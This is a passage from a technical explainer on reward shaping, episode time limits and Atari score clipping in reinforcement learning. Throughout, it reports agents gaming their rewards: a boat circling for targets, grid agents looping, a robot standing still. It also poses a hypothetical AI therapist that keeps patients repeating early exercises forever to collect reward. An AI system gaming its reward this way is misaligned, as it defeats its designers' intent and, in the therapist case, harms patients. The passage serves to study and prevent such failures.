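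Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem states that the best policies with the shaping reward are exactly the best policies without it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates the theorem's converse, that no other form of shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policies when the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards. Other forms can still preserve them in particular environments.

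By the theorem, potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the original objective is bad. If OpenAI had added such shaping to the CoastRunners score, circling would still have been the best policy. To get the boat to finish, the designers would have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing the race and use progress along the course as the potential.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of progress reward. Their agents had to reach a goal across a small grid by passing through the only gap in a wall or a line of lava, and could see only nearby cells. One reward gave points for each step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for steps that increased it. None of the 20 agents trained on it learned either task, and in tests almost every episode contained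 a loop. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells could yield about 2 discounted points, on the same scale as the return from reaching the goal. When the reward used the same distances in potential-based form, 17 of 20 agents ended with a success rate of at least 10%.

### The last state of an episode

When an episode stops at step $T$, the total shaping reward includes the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on where the agent ended up. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping subtracts each state's potential on the next step, but the last state has no next step. The usual remedy is to set the last state's potential to zero.

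Grześ shows how nonzero potentials at final states can change an agent's choice. The agent chooses between two final states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. With γ at 0.99, the first choice scores 990 and the second 109.9, so the agent prefers the final state with no reward. The same happens at any γ above about 0.1. If both final potentials are set to zero, the scores return to 0 and 100.

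A time limit can cause the same error. Suppose the boat gets 10 points for finishing, with no discounting, and its potential rises from 0 at the start to 19 just before the line. The designer sets the potential to 0 at the finish but forgets to do the same when time runs out. A boat that finishes collects 19 points of shaping on the way, loses them on the last step, and scores 10 in total. A boat that stops just short of the line and waits for time to run out keeps its 19 points. If the potential also drops to 0 when time runs out, the waiting boat scores 0.

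Grześ applies this rule to every state in which a run stops, including stops at a step limit. That is correct when the learning algorithm also assigns zero value to everything after the stop. If the limit is a truncation and the algorithm bootstraps, the potential should keep its usual value. A value estimate learned with shaping equals the original one minus Φ, so bootstrapping from that estimate at the cut already subtracts the potential. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract it twice.

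Discounting makes the leftover term smaller. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential at their limit of 324 steps, where $0.99^{324}$ is about 0.04, so at most about 4% of the potential could remain.

The zero rule also has a drawback. If the agent earns reward only for reaching the goal, every episode that misses it gets the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore lets final states keep their potentials, which gives up the guarantee but is meant to speed up learning.

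The rule can also reward a fatal step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Lava ends the episode, so its potential also had to be 0. Under the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal earned about 0.5 in shaping for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, an agent collects the same discounted shaping whether it dies or succeeds, so lava is never the best choice. But early in training, agents with this potential died in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% for agents without shaping.

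### Means rewarded as ends

The boat's targets were meant to steer players round the course, but the score rewarded hitting them as if that were the purpose of the game. Marklund and colleagues ask how much harm even a small reward of this kind can do. Their example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. The agent can stay or move. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal the agent can move straight to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state.

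With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves needs 102 steps on average for a full round and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 a step. If the designer tries to encourage the agent by giving it 1 point at the instrumental goal instead of −1, a full round earns 21 points, or about 0.21 a step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 a step. The best policy under the new reward is therefore to stay there forever, which earns −1 a step under the true reward, the lowest average possible in this environment.

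In this example, any payment above about 0.2 points, 1% of the reward at the terminal goal, is enough to hold the agent there.

For the three-state example, Marklund and colleagues consider rewards that mix the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the future reward a good policy can expect from that state. They prove that, however small the share of value in the mix, the best policy under the mixed reward stays at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

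They identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this mistake:

- Some states give high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

In CoastRunners, a boat can finish only once per race, but the targets in the lagoon keep reappearing, and hitting them does not help the boat win.

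The theorem shows that, for a given share of value, some environment is extreme enough to cause the failure. But a designer usually has a particular environment already, and a small enough payment may do no harm there. If ε were 1/15 instead of 0.01, staying would be the better choice only if the payment exceeded 1.25 points. The theorem also concerns average reward over an endless run. If rewards were instead discounted with a γ below about 0.96, with ε at 0.01 and a payment of 1 point, an agent at the instrumental goal would do better to move on and collect the 20 points.

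The same values would make an excellent potential, Φ. Ng, Harada and Russell recommended the best policy's value function as a choice of Φ. Potential-based shaping rewards the change in value, so an agent that stays put gains almost nothing. If the reward equals the value itself, the agent receives it again at every step it stays.

OpenAI suggested that a small amount of human feedback on the boat's behaviour might have stopped it from circling. But feedback can bring the problem back if people judge short clips. Marklund and colleagues assume that a person comparing two clips counts both the reward in each clip and the prospects at its end, while the standard learning method assumes they count only the reward. If each clip is a single step, the method then learns the value function, up to a constant, and uses it as the reward. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, this makes staying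 at the instrumental goal the best policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues read this as rewarding the means, since the learned reward was high while the agent climbed. The result is consistent with OpenAI's suggestion to have people evaluate whole episodes, where they could see that the boat never finished.

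Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward function, learned from therapists' transcripts, gives a reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient leaves and the rewards stop, so the system gets the most reward by repeating the early exercises forever.

### When to reward only success

A designer could avoid all this by rewarding only success, but an untrained agent may never succeed, and then it has nothing to learn from. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports an extreme case in a larger version of DoorKey, the key-and-door grid from the previous section. After 3,000 episodes of training, agents rewarded only for success succeeded 2.3% of the time, while agents that also got hand-designed bonuses for intermediate steps succeeded every time.

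Those bonuses carried no guarantee, and such bonuses did not always help. In FourRooms, where the agent only has to find its way to a goal, the success rate was 27% without bonuses and 18% with them. In the larger DoorKey grid, a language model wrote a reward function that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time.

The effect of potential-based shaping depends on the potential. On Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, agents without shaping had a final success rate of 76%, and when they failed, it was mostly because they never found the gap in the lava. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, lowered the success rate to 61%, although with so few runs this difference may be due to chance. A potential based on the shortest safe path, which leads through the gap, raised it to 93%.

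The same shortest-path potential did worse on the grid with a wall when the agents had a narrower view. All ten agents without shaping learned the task, but three of the ten with shaping never did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the negative potentials were rewarding delay. They added a constant to penalise staying put, but two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

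Rewarding only success is therefore better when untrained agents already succeed now and then. Shaping is worth its risks when they almost never do, provided the designer knows enough about how to reach the goal to reward useful steps. The potential-based form is the safer default, particularly if nobody will be watching the agent closely. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler shaping without its guarantee. Simpler shaping is defensible when engineers can watch the robot and correct the reward, and the same is true of shaping terms in driving rewards and progress rewards for tool-using agents.

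One-time bonuses are a reasonable compromise if they add up to less than the reward for success. If success is worth 1, and a key and a door are worth 0.2 each, an agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.4, however long the episode lasts. Without discounting, every successful episode then scores higher than every failed one. The bonuses can still lead an agent to choose a safe milestone over a risky attempt at the goal. For example, an agent choosing between a certain 0.4 and a 30% chance of 1 would take the 0.4.

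## Time limits in simulated walking robots

Researchers who train simulated robots to walk usually stop each episode after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000, even if the robot is still walking well. Walking has no natural end, but frequent restarts give the robot more varied practice than one long run would. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) argued that the field had largely overlooked how such a limit affects learning.

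Their argument depends on the difference between termination and truncation. If the task lasts a fixed time, such as travelling as far as possible in 300 steps, the limit is a termination. If the designer wants a robot that can keep walking indefinitely, the limit is there only to make training convenient, so it is a truncation. The reward can be the same in both cases, but the best behaviour differs, and so does the correct way to learn from the last step before the limit.

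### What to learn from the last step

Most of the algorithms in this section learn by bootstrapping, which means using one value estimate to improve another. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target, normally r plus the discounted estimate for s′.

If the task really lasts a fixed time, the agent needs to see the time left. With n steps left before the action, the target is

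$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends, for any reason} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s', n-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the limit is only a convenience, the agent doesn't need a clock, but the algorithm should keep bootstrapping at the limit:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

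Pardo and colleagues call the first treatment time-awareness and the second partial-episode bootstrapping. The standard agents they tested used neither. These agents did not receive the remaining time as an input, and their learning target for the last step of every episode was only the reward r, even when the time limit had ended the episode.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, so walking forever is worth 100 points. When the time limit interrupts a perfect walk, the second formula gives a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The standard target is 1, the same as for a step that ends in a fall.

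### The same posture with different time left

A robot in a given mid-stride posture can still earn a lot of reward with 900 steps left, but almost none with one step left. An agent with no information about the time left can't distinguish the two situations, which is called state aliasing.

If an agent receives 1 point per step with no discounting, the correct values fall from 1,000 to 1 over a 1,000-step episode. A single estimate fitted to the full returns settles near their average, about 500, so it is off by about 500 at both ends. Discounting hides much of this problem. With γ at 0.99, the correct values start near 100 and stay above 90 until about 230 steps remain. Their average is about 90, which is within 10 points of the correct value for all but the last 160 steps.

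To an agent that can't observe the elapsed time, the limit looks like a random chance that the episode will end. The chance in a given state depends on the agent's policy, so it can change as the policy changes even though the environment stays the same. For example, an agent that stands in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps sees the episode end there once every T steps, while an agent that always walks away never sees it end there.

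The smallest example in the paper is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where on each step it can stay and earn 0 points or jump to state B and earn 1 point. It cannot leave B, and it loses 1 point on every later step. With a limit of ten steps, jumping on the first step earns 1 − 9 = −8 points, never jumping earns 0, and jumping on the tenth step earns 1.

A time-aware agent can learn to wait for nine steps and then jump. Without a clock or a memory, the agent has to treat every moment in A alike, and the best it can do is stay. (Pardo and colleagues state this for any limit above one step. With a limit of exactly two, an agent that tosses a coin before each jump would average 0.25 points, but from three steps upwards nothing beats staying.)

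In a second example, the agent drives a car in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit that is worth 1 point. Waiting in the queue moves the car forward one slot with a probability of 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80%, but has a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better, at 80% against 50%. With two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking if needed succeeds 90% of the time, while overtaking first succeeds 88% of the time. The right level of risk therefore depends on the time left. Pardo and colleagues found that a time-aware agent trained with PPO learned to adjust its risk to the time left, while agents that were not given this information learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking that varied with the random seed.

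### Three agents on one grid

Pardo and colleagues compared both treatments with the standard one in the Two-Goal Gridworld. The goal in the top right corner is worth 50 points, and the goal in the bottom left is worth 20. The agent loses 1 point for each move and none for standing still. Each episode starts in a random cell and ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal. They trained three agents with γ = 0.99 using Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state.

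| Treatment | Agent sees the time left | Target at the limit | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | r | Walk to the closest goal, even if it is out of reach |
| Time-aware | Yes | r | Walk to the closest goal if there is time, otherwise stand still |
| Bootstrapping at the limit | No | r + γv(s′) | Walk to the 50-point goal |

The standard agent sets out for goals that it can't reach because value leaks from cell to cell. A cell next to the large goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49 points. For cells further away, about a third of the agent's moves are the last of an episode, when the target is only −1, and on the other two thirds it bootstraps from the next cell:

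$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(-1 + 0.99\,v(s')\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1)$$

This gives about 31 points for a cell two moves from the large goal, 20 for a cell three moves away and 12 for a cell four moves away. But the agent can't make four moves in three steps. If the small goal is also out of reach, the correct value of the last cell is 0, which the agent could get by standing still, but it walks and loses 3 points.

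This agent has the information that the best policy needs. Every episode starts with three steps left, so it would be enough to follow a fixed rule for each cell, walking if a goal is within three moves and otherwise standing still. The agent fails to learn this rule because its training targets are inconsistent. Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the complete return of each episode without bootstrapping, avoid this leak. They would still fail at the Last Moment problem, where no fixed rule is good enough.

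The other two agents' policies are each best for a different task, and the standard agent's policy is best for neither. If only three steps count, the bootstrapping agent does badly, because it will walk away from a 20-point goal next to it towards a 50-point goal that it can't reach in time. With unlimited time this is the correct choice, because even from seven moves away the large goal is worth about 40 discounted points, compared with 19 for stepping onto the small one.

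### A photo finish and a robot that stands still

Pardo and colleagues tested time-awareness on 19 standard tasks with simulated robots, most of which had a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. They added the remaining time, scaled to between −1 and 1, to the agent's input and trained with ten random seeds per task. On many of the tasks, PPO scored higher and learned more steadily with this input.

With γ at 0.99, the standard agent often kept up at first and then stopped improving, for example on the two-legged Walker2d and on Humanoid. Early in training, these robots fall over long before the time limit. As they get better, they reach it more often, so the contradictory targets become more common. Without discounting, the standard agent's training often broke down altogether, as expected from the gap between 500 and the correct values above.

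Hopper, the one-legged robot from the imitation experiments, earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying up. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent hopped efficiently until the end and then threw itself forward, which Pardo and colleagues compare to a photo finish. A robot that falls normally loses all the reward it could still have earned, but on the last steps almost none is left. The dive makes sense if the goal is to cover as much distance as possible in 300 steps, but it is useless if the designer wanted a robot that can keep hopping, because the robot would hit the ground if the simulation continued.

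The standard agent never learned the dive. When trained without discounting, it sometimes learned to stand still and collect the survival bonus. Reda and colleagues got a similar result on Walker2D with their largest survival bonus: the robot balanced but never stepped forward. The cause was different in Hopper, where hopping still earned more reward than standing, so changing the reward would have been the wrong fix. A designer whose robot stands still should check how the software treats the time limit before cutting the bonus.

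Agents that can't observe the time often still perform reasonably well. Pardo and colleagues suggest that this may be because the limit is so long that agents rarely reach it, the discount factor is low enough to mask the limit's effect, or the observations contain clues about time, such as the distance covered. A network with memory can also count steps. They still recommend supplying the time directly, since this is simpler and makes the learned policy easier to diagnose. However, if a robot always starts in the same position in a deterministic simulation, it can learn to choose its actions from the time alone, and such a policy would presumably fail if the robot were pushed.

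### Hopping on after the limit

Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and Walker2d agents in short episodes and then let them run for up to a million steps. Their only change to PPO was to keep bootstrapping when the time limit interrupted an episode. The Hopper agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time, although its training episodes had lasted only about two seconds. (The paper gives their length as 200 steps in one place and 300 in another.) On both robots, agents trained with this change scored well above standard PPO agents, even those trained with the usual 1,000-step limit.

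The evidence for long-distance hopping is the million-step run, because the published scores alone can't establish endurance. They are discounted returns with γ = 0.99, so rewards after step 500 carry less than 1% of the total weight in an endless run. A robot that fell at step 1,000 would score almost the same as one that never fell.

A third task had no natural endings. The agent controlled a ball and used it to push a cube to a target. Each time the cube arrived, the agent got 1 point and the target moved. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit reached far more targets than the standard agent. The standard agent's value updates gave no credit for reward after the fiftieth step, so it had less reason to leave the ball in a good position for the next push.

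Mishandling time limits also harms experience replay, in which an algorithm stores past steps in a buffer and learns from them repeatedly. In 2017 Zhang and Sutton showed that learning can get much worse as the buffer gets larger. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of their experiments, a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step and episodes stop after 200 steps, and found the same decline. When they let the algorithm bootstrap at the limit, it learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

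A single stored step shows how the damage can arise. Suppose an untrained agent runs out of time in a cell 40 moves from the goal. The correct target for that step is −40, but the buffer records the timeout as a true ending, so the target is −1, the same as for a step that reaches the goal. The agent soon stops running out of time in that cell, but a large buffer keeps replaying the old record. In this grid, the time limit therefore acts as an easy way to stop losing points.

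### Falls as endings

Reda and colleagues repeated the comparison with TD3, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, on four walking robots in a different simulator. Bootstrapping at the time limit again improved performance significantly, above all on the four-legged Ant and HalfCheetah, the two robots that reach the limit most easily. HalfCheetah's episodes end only at the limit, so the standard treatment gives a wrong target at the end of every episode.

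In Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid, an episode also ends when the robot falls, and Reda and colleagues kept the target at r in that case. They call a fall a natural ending, but the designer decides what counts as a fall. In Pardo and colleagues' Hopper, for example, the robot has fallen once its height drops below 0.7 metres. A real robot might get up again, but by ending the episode, the designer sets the value of everything after the fall to zero.

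As with the wolf's crashes, ending the episode at a fall deters the agent from falling only if it expects more than zero reward from carrying on. Bootstrapping at falls as well as at time limits would be a mistake, because the agent would learn to expect further reward after falling, even though its episodes end there, and would lose most of its incentive to stay upright.

### How software marks an ending

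An algorithm can only apply these rules if the environment reports why an episode stopped. For years the standard interface, OpenAI's Gym, returned one flag, called done, for every kind of ending. According to Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* for Gym, a majority of implementations of deep reinforcement learning were incorrect for this reason. Gym and its successor Gymnasium replaced the flag with two, terminated and truncated. Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* gives the matching change to the learning target:

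$$r + (1-\text{done})\,\gamma\, v(s') \quad\longrightarrow\quad r + (1-\text{terminated})\,\gamma\, v(s')$$

The designer still has to choose correctly between termination and truncation. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash just afterwards. If the finish counts as truncation, the agent drives as if the race went on, which is safer but slower. Gymnasium's built-in time limit always reports truncation, so a designer whose task really ends at the limit has to report termination instead.

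Bootstrapping at the time limit also requires the last state of the old episode, which software can easily lose. Training programs often run thousands of copies of an environment in parallel and restart each one automatically, so the next observation may already belong to a new episode. Gymnasium used to put the final observation in a side dictionary. It now returns that observation directly and restarts the environment on the following step, a change the Farama Foundation announced in *Gymnasium v1.0* (October 2024). *Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, 2026) presents a library that also has separate flags for the two kinds of ending, but it restarts the environment at once and keeps the final observation in a side dictionary. Code written for one convention can bootstrap from the wrong state under the other.

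### Errors that remain

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits but not at true endings as standard practice for algorithms that reuse old experience, but mistakes still occur. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) identify the handling of time limits as one reason SAC, an algorithm with a replay buffer, had done worse than PPO at training legged robots in thousands of parallel simulations. By default, the simulation software returned the state after the restart, so an algorithm that bootstrapped from it would estimate the future reward of a robot in mid-stride from the starting pose of the next episode.

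For SAC, Sabatini and colleagues store the last state before the restart, with a flag for the time limit, and recompute its value whenever the algorithm uses that step. Computing the right value once and storing it wouldn't be enough, because it could be about 5,000 updates out of date before the buffer discards it. The buffer holds 5 million steps, or about 25 rounds of data, and the algorithm makes 200 updates per round. The stored value would also rest on an action chosen by an old policy.

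Sabatini and colleagues combined the time-limit repair with changes to the range of the robot's actions, its initial exploration and the number of steps in each target. With all four changes, SAC matched PPO on seven robots, using reward functions that researchers had designed for PPO. Sabatini's team didn't test the time-limit repair alone, so their results don't show how much of the earlier gap between SAC and PPO came from the time limit.

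Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, found that version 3.0 of PufferLib, a library built for very fast training, still had a single flag for both kinds of ending and no way to supply a value estimate where an episode was cut off. Zehnder also describes a third kind of boundary, the end of a batch. Training programs collect experience in batches of fixed length, and a batch often stops in the middle of an episode. The algorithm needs a value estimate at that point too, even though the episode continues in the next batch.

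Such errors are hard to notice because they seldom crash a program. Code that counts the value at the edge of a batch twice, for instance, gives wrong but plausible results. Zehnder therefore checked every routine against a slow, simple version of the same calculation. The Two-Goal Gridworld could also serve as a quick test, since each treatment of the limit leads to a different policy there. The default limit can also differ between libraries. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traced score differences in three Atari games to different default caps on episode length.

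### When the value at the cut is wrong

Bootstrapping replaces the missing rewards with a prediction, so any error in the prediction carries into the training targets. With γ at 0.99, an estimate that is 20 points too high at the cut raises the full-return target for a step 50 steps earlier by about 12 points.

Pardo and colleagues note that the agent has to explore enough to make reliable predictions, which may be impossible if every short episode starts in the same place. They recommend varying the starting states widely. In the gridworld, random starts let an agent with three-step episodes learn about a goal seven moves away, because the value passes from one cell to the next across many episodes. Learning is easier in Hopper because the gait repeats, so the robot's posture at step 300 resembles postures from which it has already practised continuing. A robot on a course with a wall 400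 steps from the start would not have this advantage. If all its episodes began at the start and stopped at step 300, it would have no experience that lowered its value estimate for running towards the wall.

Some methods don't bootstrap at all. REINFORCE, in its basic form, learns from complete returns and has no value estimate to put in place of the missing rewards, a difficulty that returns with token and turn limits for language models. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a remedy without bootstrapping, which is to run the simulation past the nominal limit until discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the rewards left out after k extra steps can add up to at most

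$$\frac{\gamma^{k}\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

If rewards are at most 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, about 460 extra steps bring the maximum discounted reward still uncounted below 1 point. At γ = 0.999 it takes about 6,900, and without discounting no number of extra steps is enough.

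## Score clipping and time caps in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013, lets a program play about 60 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The agent sees the screen, chooses joystick moves, and receives changes in the game's score as reward. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues trained an algorithm called DQN on these games with the same settings for each. The games became a standard test of general learning ability.

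Researchers who test agents on Atari games usually limit the size of each reward during training and the length of each game. Limiting reward size can hide the difference between large and small rewards, and limiting game length can hide the difference between good and very good agents.

### A reward of 1,000 that counts as 1

Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* that top scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Settings that suit one of these games can make training fail in the other. Mnih and colleagues therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Castro (2025) explains in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that this let them use one learning rate for all games and made the numerical optimisation easier.

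Atari points are whole numbers, so clipping turns every gain into 1 and every loss into −1. The clipped return therefore measures how often the agent scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time. Suppose an agent has time either to collect 20 pellets worth 10 points each or to open one chest worth 1,000 points. The chest is worth five times as much as all the pellets in the game, but after clipping it is worth 1 and the pellets 20, so even two pellets would outweigh it.

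If all rewards in a game have the same size, as in Pong, where every rally is worth one point, clipping can't change which policy is best. Clipping does harm in games that mix small and large rewards. In Bowling, for example, the two agents that Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained for *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* learned to avoid strikes and spares. A perfect run of strikes brings one reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so an agent earns more by knocking the pins down one by one. Both agents averaged 29.9 points, compared with about 23 for random play and 161 for the human player usually used for comparison. As with the circling boat, more training on the same reward would not solve this.

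Castro describes clipped rewards as only partially observable, because the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, although they may come from very different situations in the game. We could equally say that the agent fully observes the rewards of a different game. Either way, researchers train it on one objective and score it on another. Discounting adds a second mismatch, because agents train with γ below 1 while published scores are undiscounted totals. Castro recommends that papers state the discount factors used in training and in evaluation, and that researchers look at games individually instead of relying on an average over all games.

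### Compressing values instead of rewards

Clipping isn't the only way to deal with large scores. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, leave the rewards alone and compress the agent's value estimates with the function

$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon z$$

where ε is a small constant. The network learns values on the compressed scale, and the agent converts them back into points before it adds new rewards or compares actions.

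They compress the value rather than each reward, and this difference matters. The next table compares both methods on the pellets and the chest, leaving out discounting and the small ε term.

| Method | 20 pellets | One chest |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | 200 | 1,000 |
| Clip each reward | 20 | 1 |
| Apply h to each reward | 46.3 | 30.6 |
| Apply h to the total | 13.2 | 30.6 |

Applying h to the total keeps the options in the right order, but applying it to each reward would still make the pellets look better, because the square roots of 20 small rewards add up to more than the square root of one large reward.

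Sullivan and colleagues tested a related method on 57 Atari games. They added to PPO a set of techniques from DreamerV3, an algorithm known for working on many tasks with the same settings. One of these, symlog, compresses the targets for PPO's value estimates with a logarithm, so that 1 becomes 0.7 and 1,000 becomes 6.9. Without score clipping, the full set recovered most of the performance that PPO normally gains from clipping, and symlog contributed by far the most. With clipping, the techniques made little difference overall, and symlog on its own made results slightly worse. Plain PPO with clipping still did slightly better than unclipped PPO with all the techniques.

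These results support clipping as a default for someone who wants decent scores on many games with little effort. They are weaker evidence about games like Bowling, because Sullivan and colleagues compare medians over all 57 games, and a few games in which clipping reverses the best choice would hardly move a median. A designer with a single task that has rare, large rewards should compress them instead of clipping them.

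### Ending the episode with a life

Many Atari games give the player several lives. DQN and some of its successors ended a training episode when the agent lost its first life, but kept counting test scores until the game was over. In training, any reward after the lost life therefore counts as zero, as it does after a walking robot falls.

Ending the episode when the agent loses a life can change what it should do. Suppose an agent expects 50 more discounted points if it stays alive, and 45 if it dies and continues with its next life. It can grab 10 points nearby, but doing so will kill it. If the episode continues until game over, grabbing the points is worth 10 + 45 = 55, which is more than 50, so the agent should do it. If the episode ends when the life is lost, grabbing them is worth only 10, so the agent should stay alive instead.

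Ending the episode when the agent loses a life can still help. The agent gets an immediate, clear signal that dying is bad, whereas losing the first of several lives may otherwise not reduce its score until much later. Toromanoff and colleagues consider this an unfair advantage over agents that have to learn the value of a life for themselves. They follow a 2018 recommendation by Machado and colleagues to end episodes only at game over. This makes some games unexpectedly harder, because the player has to press a particular button after losing a life, and an agent that hasn't learned to do so can be stuck for a long time.

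Castro trained DQN with and without ending the episode when a life is lost, and found that the choice can greatly affect performance. By default, Dopamine and Gymnasium continue the episode after a lost life, while CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end it. Two researchers can therefore train the same algorithm on the same game with different objectives without noticing.

Similar problems arise when language models that process images play these games. *AtariBench* (2026) notes that if an evaluation ends when the player runs out of lives, a short instruction to survive can change both episode length and reward. It therefore scores every model over a fixed 30 seconds of play and restarts the game immediately if it ends early. Dying no longer reduces the time available for scoring, but a model also gets less credit for surviving a long time.

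### Tied at the time limit

By 2019 most papers stopped each game after 30 minutes of play, while Machado and colleagues had used 5 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues showed that this difference made published scores hard to compare. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a trained agent never dies and keeps scoring at a roughly constant rate, so its score after 30 minutes is about six times its score after 5.

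The cap also makes strong agents look alike. On Atlantis and Video Pinball, the reported scores of three leading agents were almost the same because all three had survived until the limit. The remaining differences came from minor variation and were of little use for comparing the algorithms. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) lists similarly close Atlantis scores for three quite different algorithms: 826,660 for Rainbow, 841,200 for LASER and 849,968 for IMPALA.

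Toromanoff and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, without a time cap. Rainbow combines DQN with six improvements, and Rainbow-IQN replaces one of them with a newer method for predicting the distribution of returns. They recorded each agent's score after 5 minutes, after 30 minutes and at the end of the game, so the differences between columns in the next table come only from the time limit used for scoring.

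| Game | Agent | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Rainbow | 129,392 | 858,765 | Never ended | 10,604,840 |
| Atlantis | Rainbow-IQN | 130,475 | 839,433 | Never ended | 10,604,840 |
| Asteroids | Rainbow | 1,717 | 1,717 | 1,717 | 10,506,650 |
| Asteroids | Rainbow-IQN | 30,839 | 159,426 | Never ended | 10,506,650 |
| Up N Down | Rainbow | 52,599 | 105,213 | 105,213 | 82,840 |
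| Up N Down | Rainbow-IQN | 56,646 | 110,656 | 110,908 | 82,840 |

"Never ended" means the agent was still playing and scoring after 100 hours. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN reached about 1.5% of the human record in 30 minutes, but without a time limit it could keep playing until it passed any record. It did so in all five training runs, while Rainbow did so in none. In Up N Down, both agents beat the record, but a 5-minute cap would have hidden this.

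Human players set many of these records over several hours. At Rainbow's scoring rate, matching the Atlantis record would take about six hours, so Rainbow couldn't have matched it under a 30-minute cap.

To summarise the results, Toromanoff and colleagues put each score on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record. If the agent scores a, random play scores r and the record is w, the normalised score is

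$$s = \frac{a-r}{|w-r|}$$

| Agent | Measure | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Median | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow | Mean | 14.86% | 17.09% | 24.54% |
| Rainbow | Records beaten | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | Median | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN | Mean | 17.62% | 20.18% | 30.89% |
| Rainbow-IQN | Records beaten | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The medians hardly change because most games ended well before the limit. Rainbow's score rose after the 30-minute mark in only four of the 61 games. The means change more, and the gap between the agents grows from about 3 percentage points with a 30-minute limit to 6 without a limit.

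Nearly all of that increase comes from Asteroids. A game that never ends has no finite score, so the team scored it as 200% of the record. One such game adds 200/58, or about 3.4 percentage points, to an average over the 58 games with known records. The difference in Asteroids is real, but the size of its effect on the mean depends on the choice of 200%.

### Beginner scores and world records

Before 2019, researchers usually compared agents with the human scores that Mnih and colleagues had published. On that scale, 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a games tester they had employed. Researchers label these human scores differently, which affects how impressive it sounds to beat them. Toromanoff and colleagues call them a beginner baseline, Fan calls them the human average, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) calls them professional.

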